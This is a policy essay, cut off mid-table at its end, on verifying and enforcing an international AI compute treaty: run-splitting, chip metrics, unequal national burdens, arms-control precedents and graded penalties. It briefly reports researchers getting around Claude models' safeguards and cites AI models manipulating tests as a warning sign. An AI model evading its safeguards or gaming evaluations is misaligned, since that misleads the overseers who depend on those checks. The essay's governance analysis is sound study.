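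Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI work, she would put it under export controls the next day. In April 2025 the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20, then agreed that summer to grant licences. One government can change its own rules this quickly, but a treaty's members would have to negotiate each change, possibly with the country that benefits from the gap.

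### One AI project in several parts

The parties to an AI treaty would have to decide which activities count as one. The table lists four ways to divide a project.

| Parts | What the treaty could add up | What inspectors would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Several runs | All the training behind one set of weights, including any earlier model it started from | Where the weights came from |
| Several sites | All chips that work on the same job | What each site's chips were doing |
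| Several owners | All runs and chips under common control | Who really controls each company |
| Several stages | Original training, post-training and the production of training data | How much computation each stage used |

Scher and colleagues' draft limits each run separately, so a developer could get around it by splitting training into several runs. Ten rounds of post-training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each stay below the limit of 10^23 but together use nine times that much. The EU's one-third allowance for companies that modify someone else's model leaves a similar gap.

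The draft's definition of a chip cluster made it hard to catch a state that spread a forbidden run across many small sites. This would still be a violation, because the definition included chips that work together over a network. But inspectors who found one such site would have to prove that it was working with the others, and its owner could deny it.

In April 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft, responded by adding a memory limit. Owners now have to register a cluster if it is faster than sixteen H100s or has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount sixteen H100s hold. Under the speed limit alone, an owner could have kept 50 of the older A100s in one place without registering them. Sixteen of the 80-gigabyte version now reach the memory limit. The change also settles the rounding dispute over sixteen H200s, since they hold far more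 memory than the new limit.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) claims that the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and makes an evader use five times as many sites. The figures come from the author's own simulator, which extrapolates from published experiments to untested scales. The full research report had not yet appeared. The figures are best read as rough estimates from an organisation that supports the treaty.

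If the estimates are about right, the number of sites probably matters more than the cost. A government that expected a lasting lead over its rivals might pay double. But MIRI estimates that the network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and any technician could report it.

### Closing the gaps with more numbers

Adding up related activity works best when the connection is a matter of fact. For example, a treaty could count a model's training together with that of every model whose weights it started from. If inspectors had reliable records of the weights, they could apply this rule without asking why the developer had trained in stages. Ownership is harder to use because any fixed test creates another threshold that companies can stay just below. If a treaty combined the activity of companies when a common owner held more than half of each, some owners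 would hold 49% to avoid the rule.

Adding too much together can also cause problems. *Currency Transaction Reports* (GAO, 2024), an audit for the US Congress, found that banks were sometimes unsure which transactions to combine, and that large reports combining unrelated people didn't help some police agencies. Similarly, if a treaty added up all of an owner's training in a year, a university with ten unrelated projects of 2 × 10^23 FLOP each would exceed 10^24 FLOP.

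Since a treaty binds states, it could instead cap the total training compute on each state's territory, much as the London treaty capped each navy's heavy cruisers. Dividing a project among companies or sites within the country would then not get around the cap. Governments could still move part of the work abroad, and they would have to agree on each country's share before the treaty could set the caps.

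A second metric can make a rule easier or harder to evade, depending on whether the rule applies to anything that exceeds either limit or only to things that exceed both. Under the 2022 export rule, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by reducing link speed alone. Under MIRI's amendment, a cluster needs registration if it exceeds either limit, so staying below the computing-speed limit is no longer enough if the cluster exceeds the memory limit. However, the amendment also covers more innocent owners. A laboratory with ten H200s now has to register, although its chips are well below the computing-speed limit.

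The draft by Scher and colleagues already has a monitored band, because it requires approval for every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A developer could split 3 × 10^24 FLOP of work into three or four runs to stay under the band's upper limit, but would need at least 300 runs to stay below the band entirely. The approvals would also give inspectors the records they need to add up the compute used across runs.

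People can also cluster just below the lower edge of a band, as the H20 shows. In September 2026 the US Treasury renewed an order requiring money-transfer and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026), the Treasury also encouraged them to report customers who seemed to be splitting payments to stay under $1,000. But crossing the lower edge usually has smaller consequences, so there is less reason to avoid it. A developer just above 10^22 FLOP has to accept paperwork and monitoring, while a state just above 10^24 loses its chip supply.

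Revising a rule can close gaps that its drafters missed, if the revision comes soon enough. The US government took a year to close the gap that had allowed A800 and H800 sales to China. The naval powers took eight years to redefine aircraft carriers, and Congress took fourteen to ban splitting deposits. Even a quick revision can't undo earlier sales, and the 2023 rule couldn't bring back the H800s already in China.

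Without a fixed schedule, revision may never happen. According to GAO, the Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation, and the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880. The rule therefore covers ever smaller transactions in real terms, and the number of reports rose by about 62% between 2002 and 2023. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported that the Treasury was considering higher thresholds in September 2026. A compute limit instead becomes looser over time, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models without exceeding it.

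An AI treaty could lower its limit on a fixed schedule, for example by half each year, unless the members agreed otherwise. This would avoid a vote on every change, but it would commit the members to a guess about future algorithms. Each state would know the limit in advance, and nobody would have to decide whether a particular developer had gone too far.

### A clause against avoidance

These remedies can't cover every arrangement that nobody anticipated, so many tax systems have a general anti-avoidance clause. Britain's, which dates from 2013, applies when a tax advantage is a main purpose of an arrangement and entering into it can't reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority has to get an independent panel's opinion before using the clause.

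An AI treaty could similarly forbid members to arrange any activity mainly to avoid a limit. This would cover all four kinds of division in the table and others the drafters had missed. But somebody would have to decide why a state had arranged its work that way, a judgment that numerical limits were meant to avoid. Four runs of 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP may be parts of one forbidden project or four attempts at the same small model with different settings. Two companies with similar plans may be fronts for a ministry or genuine competitors.

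The American tax agents inferred purpose from a pattern of deposits and mostly caught people whose money was legal. Governments judging a rival's training runs would have less access to the evidence and stronger reasons to assume bad intent. A general clause can't support an automatic penalty, because every case under it would require a judgment about purpose.

The treaty could limit the damage by making judgments under the clause apply only to future training. If an independent panel concluded that four runs belong to one project, it could order the state to count them together from then on, without punishing it for the past. The four runs already total 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so any further training on that project would be a violation that inspectors could establish from the records. The penalty could therefore remain automatic.

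A state would then get away with structuring once. That is tolerable for an unregistered cluster, which the state can register late, but much less tolerable for a training run, because the state would already have the weights by the time the panel ruled.

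## Equal numbers, unequal burdens

A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would burden some states far more than others, even if nobody evaded it by splitting training runs or hiding chips. The limit would be the same for the United States and Kenya, but of the two, only the United States has companies that train above it today and would have to stop.

When governments call a treaty equal, they can mean that:

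- every state follows the same rule
- every state bears the same cost
- every state ends up with the same security against the others.

An automatic trigger can apply the same rule to every state, because inspectors can compare any state's total with 10^24. They have no way to measure whether two governments gave up equally much or are now equally safe.

### One cap and three states

Suppose the leading AI state has a million H100-equivalents and has already trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as the largest known runs in 2025. A close rival has 260,000 domestically made chips, each half as fast as an H100, for a total of 130,000 H100-equivalents. A third state has 200 H100-equivalents and no large models. All three accept the ban, and their chips run at half their top speed on average.

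| | Leader | Rival | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 | 130,000 | 200 |
| Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | 34 minutes | 4 hours | 4 months |
| Runs of that size possible in a year | 15,600 | 2,000 | 3 |
| Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 12 days | 3 months | 160 years |

All three states face the same rule, but the leader and the rival have to abandon their next models, while the third state gives up nothing it could have done with its present chips. Their security would also differ if the treaty collapsed. The leader could repeat its largest run in 12 days and the rival would finish 78 days later, but the third state couldn't respond to either.

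The treaty could make the leader and the rival equally secure by cutting the leader to 130,000 H100-equivalents, but the leader would then lose 87% of its capacity and the rival none. If each state instead switched off half its chips, the losses would look more equal, but the leader's head start would double to 156 days. The third state would lose 100 chips that its hospitals and weather service might need, even though it threatens no one. A higher training limit for the third state would make up for this, but the states would no longer be under the same rule, and the other two could move their projects there.

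### Who holds the chips

The gap between the imaginary leader and rival is close to one estimate of the real gap between the United States and China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power in March 2025 and China had 15%. The dataset behind these often-quoted shares covers only 10 to 20% of the world total, though the researchers checked the shares against other data.

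| Location | Speed with 16-bit numbers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 850,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 110,000 |
| European Union | 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 50,000 |

The American lead over China is 4.8 to 1 in the first column of figures and 7.7 to 1 in the second, for the same machines. To calculate H100-equivalents, Pilz and colleagues divided each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports, down to 8 bits, by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip that can't calculate with 8-bit numbers therefore counts for about half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison. If a treaty set national quotas in proportion to existing capacity, this choice of precision would matter more to China than most of the clauses it negotiated.

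More recent figures put China's share lower. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for China as lower bounds because little information about Chinese computing is public.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. China had legally bought or made roughly 1.2 million more, so the total could be from 1.5 to 2.8 million. If a treaty based quotas on declared chips, China would have to either declare chips smuggled in violation of American law or accept a smaller quota.

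A chip's location doesn't show who controls it. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is outside the United States. If a treaty capped the computing power located in each country, an American cloud company could use up most of a small country's allowance.

### How technical choices shift the burden

A limit on each training run favours states with many chips. The leader in the example could do 15,600 maximum-size runs a year and learn something from each, whereas the third state could do only three. An annual total for each country would narrow this gap. If every state were allowed 10^26 FLOP a year, the leader and the rival could use the same amount, though the third state still couldn't use its full allowance. But an equal total per country gives Luxembourg as much as India. A total based on population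 would give China about four times as much as the United States, which Washington would be unlikely to accept.

Whether chips are rated by speed or by memory also affects which side benefits. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950DT, is about half as fast as an H100 by Epoch AI's estimate, but it has 144 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80. The table compares how many of these chips and how many Nvidia B300s an owner could leave unregistered before and after MIRI added a memory limit to the draft. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast and has 288 gigabytes of memory.

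| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Most chips an owner can leave unregistered under the speed limit alone | 4 | 31 |
| Most under the speed and memory limits together | 4 | 8 |
| Combined speed of those chips, in H100-equivalents | 13.7 | 4.0 |

The memory limit cuts the Huawei owner's allowance by three quarters but makes no difference to the owner of B300s. MIRI had a sound technical reason for adding the limit, so a metric can favour one side without anyone intending it.

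Under a national cap based on speed alone, China would have the advantage. For each H100-equivalent of speed, Huawei's 950DT has 3.4 times the memory and memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300. The extra memory and bandwidth help most when a chip is writing answers, because it has to read the model's weights repeatedly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Huawei's advantage would be smaller in practice, since Nvidia's more mature software gets more performance out of its chips.

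Requiring both sides to switch off equal amounts of computing power wouldn't cost them the same either. If Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000 and Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, switching off 10,000 H100-equivalents would idle about $120 million worth of B300s or $400 million worth of 950DTs.

Less efficient chips are also harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about twice the figure assumed in the earlier estimates of which sites satellites can detect. A secret site built with such chips would need about twice the electricity and cooling of an H100 site of the same capacity, so satellite monitoring would expose Chinese violations more readily than American ones.

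### Existing models and a freeze

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their draft treaty would let people keep using these models. It could hardly stop them from using the ones whose weights are already public, which a state without AI companies can download. But the leading companies do not release the weights of their best models. A treaty that limits training but not use would therefore leave those companies with products that nobody else could legally build, along with most of the chips to run them. The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would be hardest on countries whose languages these models handle badly.

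A freeze on chips would likewise preserve today's ranking, but China might do better with a freeze than without one over the next few years, because the gap is widening. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, and thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. However, the halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last decades. That would make it less attractive to China's leaders if they expect to catch up in the 2030s, when Huawei plans to be stacking layers of circuits to make up for its less advanced manufacturing.

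The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. Japan accepted the lower number partly because the other two agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made Japan safer in its own waters. In effect, the negotiators used unequal numbers to bring security closer to equal. Many Japanese officers saw only the ratio and resented it. In the mid-1930s Japan demanded equal limits, and it left the treaty system when the others refused.

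The same penalty doesn't hurt every state equally. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, so a halt in sales that included ordinary chips would probably hurt China more. A halt in sales of AI chips alone might hurt it less, because American export controls already keep the best ones from Chinese buyers.

### Nuclear inspections and the 1967 cut-off

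The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) openly sets different rules for two classes of state. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other state that joins has to renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use. The five have no such duty, though all have volunteered some civilian plants for inspection.

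As a result, the agency has done much of its work in countries that few people suspected. Around 1990, Japan, West Germany and Canada took up well over half of its inspection effort, because they had large nuclear industries and no weapons. The IAEA's standard agreement of 1971 ties the maximum amount of routine inspection to the size of each plant. A reactor can receive up to 50 inspector-days a year. For a large plant that handles plutonium, the maximum is

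days = 30 × √E

where E is roughly the number of kilograms of plutonium it holds or processes in a year, whichever is greater. A plant with 2,500 kg can receive up to 1,500 inspector-days, and one with four times as much can receive 3,000. This formula is the same for every non-nuclear state. It produces very different burdens, but they follow the amount of dangerous material fairly well.

The exemption for the five nuclear powers is harder to defend on those grounds, since they hold most of the world's weapons material. West Germany and Japan complained during the negotiations that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the same inspections, except those important to national security. The offer did little to prevent the spread of weapons, but it made the burden of inspection somewhat more equal.

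If inspectors of an AI treaty went where the chips are, they would do most of their work in the United States. The leading power would then be heavily inspected, as Japan and West Germany were under the NPT, unless it negotiated an exemption.

The cut-off date has held for more than half a century, and the treaty has 191 parties. But India, which first tested in 1974, never joined and has long called the treaty discriminatory. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, partly because they thought the five had done too little to disarm. None of the nuclear-armed states took part.

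An AI treaty that exempted existing models would also have a cut-off date, and its drafters could follow the NPT by choosing one that had already passed. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, after its cut-off date, so no government could rush to qualify. If negotiators announced a future date for AI, companies with enough chips would try to finish their largest models before then.

### Missiles and emissions

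The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both superpowers from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, because the Soviet Union had built more. The ban didn't cover similar missiles on ships and aircraft, where the United States was stronger. Russian leaders later complained that the treaty had favoured a naval power over a land power.

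The INF Treaty also benefited countries that had not joined it. In 2017 an American admiral told Congress that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. The United States withdrew in 2019, mainly over alleged Russian violations, but it also cited China's missiles. A training cap agreed only by Washington and Beijing would likewise leave other countries free to exceed it, although they would need far more chips to do so.

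The Kyoto Protocol tried to spread the costs of cutting emissions more fairly by giving rich countries different targets. The European Union had to cut its emissions by 8% from 1990 levels, the United States by 7% and Japan by 6%, while Australia could increase its emissions by 8%. The EU then divided its target among its members, from a 28% cut for Luxembourg to a 27% increase for Portugal. China, India and other developing countries had no numerical targets.

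Choosing 1990 as the base year also favoured some countries. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, but its emissions had already fallen by about a third with the collapse of Soviet industry. It could meet its target without effort and had allowances left to sell. A treaty that froze chip stocks on a particular date would give a similar windfall to whoever had just finished a large data centre.

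In July 1997, five months before governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries without committing developing ones. The United States never ratified Kyoto. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each state chooses its own target, which avoids bargaining over a common formula but leaves inspectors with no common limit to enforce.

### Is an unequal effect unfair?

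Defenders of a single training cap can argue that it should restrict the leader most, because the leader is closest to building something dangerous. A ban on drink-driving also restricts drinkers more than non-drinkers, and few people consider that unfair. If a state with a million H100s could repeat its largest run in 12 days, and one with 200 would need 160 years for the same run, the cap should restrict the first state more.

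This is a good defence of the cap, but it doesn't extend to the exemption for existing models. The exemption helps the states with the most capable models, so the burden is lightest where the danger is greatest. It may still be necessary, because no government will give up its whole AI industry and nobody can recall weights that are already public. But the leading states can't justify the exemption by saying that they accept the same cap as everyone else.

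Critics also object that the leaders choose the metric. The draft's measure of chip speed comes from American export rules, and its unit is an American company's product. The burden on each side depends on whether the measure counts speed, memory or both, and at which precision, not on the unit's name. Those choices can make a three-to-one difference. An engineer can explain why memory matters for hidden training but can't say how much extra burden on Chinese owners is acceptable. The parties have to bargain over that before they sign, and they can do so honestly only if each side sees how the formula treats its own chips.

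Different limits for different states could correct some of these imbalances, but once one state gets an allowance, every other state has a reason to ask for one, as the EU's members did. A state facing a penalty could also demand a review of its quota. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone largely avoided these problems by using a formula. A developing country got ten extra years to meet the limits if it used less than 0.3 kg per person of the main ozone-destroying chemicals a year. Negotiators had to bargain over the 0.3 kg threshold, but after that nobody had to decide which countries deserved more time. A treaty can therefore treat states differently and still be enforced automatically, as long as a measurable fact determines which states get which treatment.

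### States with little compute

China has presented itself as a champion of equal access. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it said that all countries, whatever their size or strength, should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and called for developing countries to have more say. It also opposed technological monopolies, an obvious reference to American export controls. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity.

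Many of those countries want more AI. The African Union's AI strategy of 2024 calls for investment in computing infrastructure, data and skills. They would see a freeze agreed before they have any large data centres much as India saw the 1967 cut-off. They have also had little part in writing the existing rules. A UN advisory body examined seven international AI governance initiatives in 2024 and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them.

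Scher and colleagues' draft would leave most of these countries without a vote. The United States and China, as the Executive Council's first members, could each veto the technical staff's decisions. The council can invite other states of its choosing to join a debate. A Kenyan university would need approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors to train a model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a month's work for sixteen H100s. An American university would need the same two approvals, but its own government would provide one of them. Kenya would have no say over either run. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips.

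Scher and colleagues cite the board that oversees nuclear inspections as a precedent for the council, but that board has 35 members and no state has a veto. They argue more convincingly that the agreement is worthless without both the United States and China, and that a small council can change the limits quickly when the technology changes. The council's members would also pay for the regular budget. Scher and colleagues leave room for more members and expect other states to join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. China would face an awkward choice because the draft would give it a privilege over the developing countries whose equality it defends.

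Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomatic forum AI Safety Connect, suggested in The Korea Times that middle powers pool their researchers and computing budgets. He argued that this would give them leverage and a more legitimate role in checking what others do. Some countries with little computing power already have leverage. The Netherlands has ASML and South Korea has two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, so a treaty that tracks chips from the factory needs their cooperation from the start. Kenya has nothing comparable to withhold, and would depend on the council's invitation or on a group of states willing to bargain together.

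## Sorting the violations and designing an even-handed regime

Kenya would need less bargaining power if every state that broke a rule faced the same consequence without a vote. Only some rules can be enforced this way. The table applies the six tests to ten violations, assuming that drafters have already settled the counting rules, margins and deadlines.

| Violation | Definable | Observable | Attributable | Free of excuses | Relevant | Hard to sidestep | Treatment |
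|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed filing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Automatic |
| Refused inspection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Automatic |
| Unregistered cluster found on site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Automatic |
| Declared run above the cap | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Automatic unless rebutted |
| False declaration | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Automatic unless rebutted |
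| Banned chip transfer | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Automatic unless rebutted |
| Undeclared run inferred from intelligence | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Political |
| Dangerous capability | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Political |
| Banned research | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Political |
| Prohibited military use | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Political |

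Inspectors can record a missed filing, a refused inspection or an unregistered cluster themselves, and the state can end each violation within days. An unregistered private cluster counts as a violation by the state once the government has missed its deadline to switch off or register the chips.

A declared run above the cap is less certain, because the total depends on meters and on estimates such as the chips' utilisation. The state should have a chance to show that a meter was faulty. If inspectors count 3,000 chips where a state declared 2,000, the state may be able to show that the other 1,000 came through an approved transfer. For banned transfers, the treaty could presume that the state that last registered a chip exported it, unless that state had reported the chip stolen before inspectors found it abroad. The accused state holds the records in all these cases, so requiring it to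 produce them is reasonable.

Other members often can't check intelligence about an undeclared training run without exposing the source. In February 2003 the United States presented intelligence on Iraqi weapons to the UN Security Council, and much of it turned out to be wrong. A high score on an agreed test for a dangerous capability could trigger a penalty, but a low score couldn't safely end it, so someone would have to decide when to lift the penalty. Whether research is banned or a military use is prohibited depends on what people intend or how carefully they supervise a machine, and no instrument measures either.

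### What current proposals do after a violation

Scher and colleagues define many violations with numbers but leave nearly every response to judgment. A member that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council decides whether there was a violation. The council can then require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Because the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

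But a member doesn't have to wait for the council if it has "credible evidence" that anyone is violating the agreement to develop superintelligence, or is about to. It may then take Protective Actions that are necessary and proportionate. Under the draft's presumption of purpose, an unauthorised run above the compute limit could count as that evidence. The member should try measures such as sanctions first, except in an emergency, and must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping. Other members agree not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States could veto a finding that it was wrong to bomb a data centre. Kenya would have the same right to act, but it has no bombers and would have no veto.

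Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself as it sees fit, and that written conditions make abuse less likely. That is probably true, but it means the harshest consequence in the draft can depend on one government's reading of evidence that others haven't seen.

The draft comes closest to automatic enforcement in its rules for monitored data centres. If the inspectorate can't get enough assurance that chips aren't doing forbidden work, the owner has to power them off. Nobody has to accuse the owner, but the inspectorate still judges how much assurance is enough.

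In War on the Rocks, Daley considers an agreement that would let the United States and China train models of any size but require them to declare large runs and let each other monitor them. They would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on the consequences. A jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access if the evidence suggested a breach. The agreement would support an automatic trigger if the parties listed the specific breaches. If they wrote only "significant breach", it would have the same weakness as snapback, which required a government to decide whether Iran's conduct was significant.

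In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes that the two countries agree on early warning signs that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than safeguards. Specified development steps would slow or pause when those signs appeared. Her examples include rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computing use. Inspectors could meter only the computing use. Somebody would have to judge whether the growth in research was "rapid" or the attempts at manipulation were more "sophisticated".

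Governments may accept a required slowdown on weaker evidence than a penalty would need, because it doesn't imply that anyone broke the treaty. But the parties would have to decide who slows down. If only the state with the warning signs has to, it has a reason to hide them. If both have to, a state that is falling behind could slow its rival by letting its own warning signs worsen.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that rules can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. An audit would establish the facts, but a treaty would also have to specify which facts count as a violation.

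The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six American companies signed on 29 September 2026, doesn't do this. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The companies say they "believe" that each of them "should" have four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former negotiator of American security agreements with foreign investors, calls such wording unfalsifiable. The companies make a firmer promise that they "will meet regularly", but the accord gives no dates, so nobody could tell when they had missed a meeting.

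### Matching the consequence to the evidence

When the evidence is weak, the consequence should be mild and easy to reverse. One way to grade the consequences is as follows.

| Evidence | Consequence | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tip, a test result or a gap in the records | Notice to the state, then an inspection | Nobody, once the request is complete | Inspectors finish the agreed check |
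| A filing still missing after the cure period, a refused inspection, or a cluster still unregistered after the deadline | No chip deliveries and no approval of new training runs | Nobody | The state files, admits the inspectors or registers the chips |
| A measured overrun, a false chip count or a chip traced abroad | The same suspension, for a fixed period | An expert panel within 30 days, if the state disputes the facts | The period runs out or the panel accepts the rebuttal |
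| Disputed intelligence, capability or purpose | Sanctions, surrender of chips or force | A council vote | Another vote |

For a run above the cap, the length of the suspension could depend on the size of the run:

months = 12 × log₁₀(C / L)

where C is the certified total and L is the limit. If L is 10^24 FLOP, a run of 3 × 10^24 would bring a suspension of 5.7 months, and a run of 10^26 would bring two years. To allow for a 30% measurement error, the suspension would apply only above 1.43 × 10^24, where it would last just under two months. The same error could put the certified total for the 3 × 10^24 run anywhere from 2.3 × 10^24 to 4.3 × 10^24, and the suspension would then last between 4.4 and 7.6 months. A state could live with that more easily than with a measurement error that decided between no penalty and a severe one. Two years without new chips still might not deter a government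 that expected a lasting lead from the larger run, so the council would need the power to add sanctions.

A halt in exports alone would have little effect on a state that makes its own chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, however, an inspectorate has to authorise and track every transfer of AI chips, including transfers within a country. If a violation suspended those authorisations, neither Nvidia nor a Chinese factory would be allowed to deliver chips to a Chinese data centre. Inspectors at the factory could record a forbidden delivery but could not stop it.

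Scher and colleagues also mention a stronger device that they left out of the draft. Manufacturers could build locks into new chips so that they run only while several countries keep renewing their licences. If a violation stopped the renewal, the chips would shut down without action by customs officers, and the penalty would reach chips the state already owned. But a faulty reading could then switch off a hospital's computers, and few governments would give a rival that power over their economy. Such a lock would be better suited to a state leaving the treaty than to one 50% over a limit.

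### Evidence that justifies an inspection but not a penalty

An innocent state that is inspected loses some time and secrecy but keeps its chips. A treaty can therefore use evidence of capability or purpose to start an inspection even when that evidence is too uncertain to justify a penalty.

Suppose a model scores above an agreed level on a test of cyberattacks. That score could automatically trigger an inspection of the data centre where the developer trained it. Inspectors would check the run's total compute, the chip register and whether the code used only approved techniques. If the total was above the cap, the penalty would be based on that total, and nobody would have to decide how dangerous the model was. If the developer had broken no rule, the state would face no penalty, but the score might still show that better algorithms had made the cap too loose. Scher and colleagues would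 use evaluations of declared models to inform such changes to the limits.

Evidence of purpose can also prompt an inspection. If a technician reports that a laboratory is developing a way to train models across hidden sites, inspectors can't measure the laboratory's intentions, but they can visit the addresses the technician names and count the chips. A false tip would subject the state to a needless visit, and a limit on visits would keep a rival from sending false tips every week.

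*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty in which a compute threshold would determine which developers must undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could then pause development if, in its judgment, the risks were unacceptable. The draft by Scher and colleagues likewise lets its inspectorate pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities. Such a pause delays the developer without declaring the state in violation of the treaty.

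Imposing a heavy consequence as soon as a capability concern arises can cause trouble even within one country. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to provide Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and the government acted within about 24 hours. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern. The company shut both models down worldwide, and public access to Fable 5 returned only on 30 June. Rasser blames the lack of proportionate remedies and of a standard process for evaluating such risks. If China had demanded the same shutdown under a treaty, Washington would probably have seen it as an attack on an American company.

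Inspections would do little about prohibited military use, since no army will let a rival watch it choose targets. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests preventing some violations instead of punishing them. States would deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) designed to follow orders unless an order would break a named treaty. The paper calls this a "self-executing" commitment. But the agent would have to judge whether an operation was a "major" military action, and other governments would need proof that the army wasn't also using agents without the restriction.

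### The same overrun in the United States and Kenya

Suppose an American company and a Kenyan company each declare a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP and actually use 3 × 10^24. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the overruns could lead to sanctions against Kenya alone. Automatic rules would remove the American veto, but the two cases would still differ.

The American company has 10,000 H100s, which can finish the run in a week at half their top speed. By the time inspectors have checked the logs, the company already has the trained weights. The US government then has thirty days to dispute the total, and it can hire engineers to challenge the meters, the formula and the assumed utilisation. It may also ask for a waiver. Under the draft, the head of the inspectorate can exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities they consider safe. That official serves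 for four years and needs American consent to be reappointed.

If the panel confirms the overrun and nobody grants a waiver, chip deliveries to the United States stop for 5.7 months. Its other data centres keep running, but it falls behind on replacing about a tenth of its chips, assuming that it normally replaces a fifth each year and that every supplier complies, including those in Taiwan.

The Kenyan company has 200 H100s and would need almost a year for the run. Inspectors who read the meters every month would see the total pass 10^24 FLOP after about four months. They could stop the run before it reached the 1.43 × 10^24 FLOP that triggers the suspension, so Kenya might escape a penalty because its chips are slow.

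If inspectors missed the overrun until the end, Kenya would be worse off at every later step. It has fewer engineers who could find a mistake in the inspectors' calculation. If the model were a medical one that deserved an exemption, Kenya would have no influence over the official who grants it, and the United States or China could veto it. Chip suppliers would lose almost nothing by obeying the suspension. If Kenya had ordered 1,000 H100s for a national data centre, the suspension would delay a sixfold increase in its computing power.

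The table marks the points where someone still exercises discretion in both versions, with a way to narrow each.

| Decision | Who makes it | How a powerful state can use it | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
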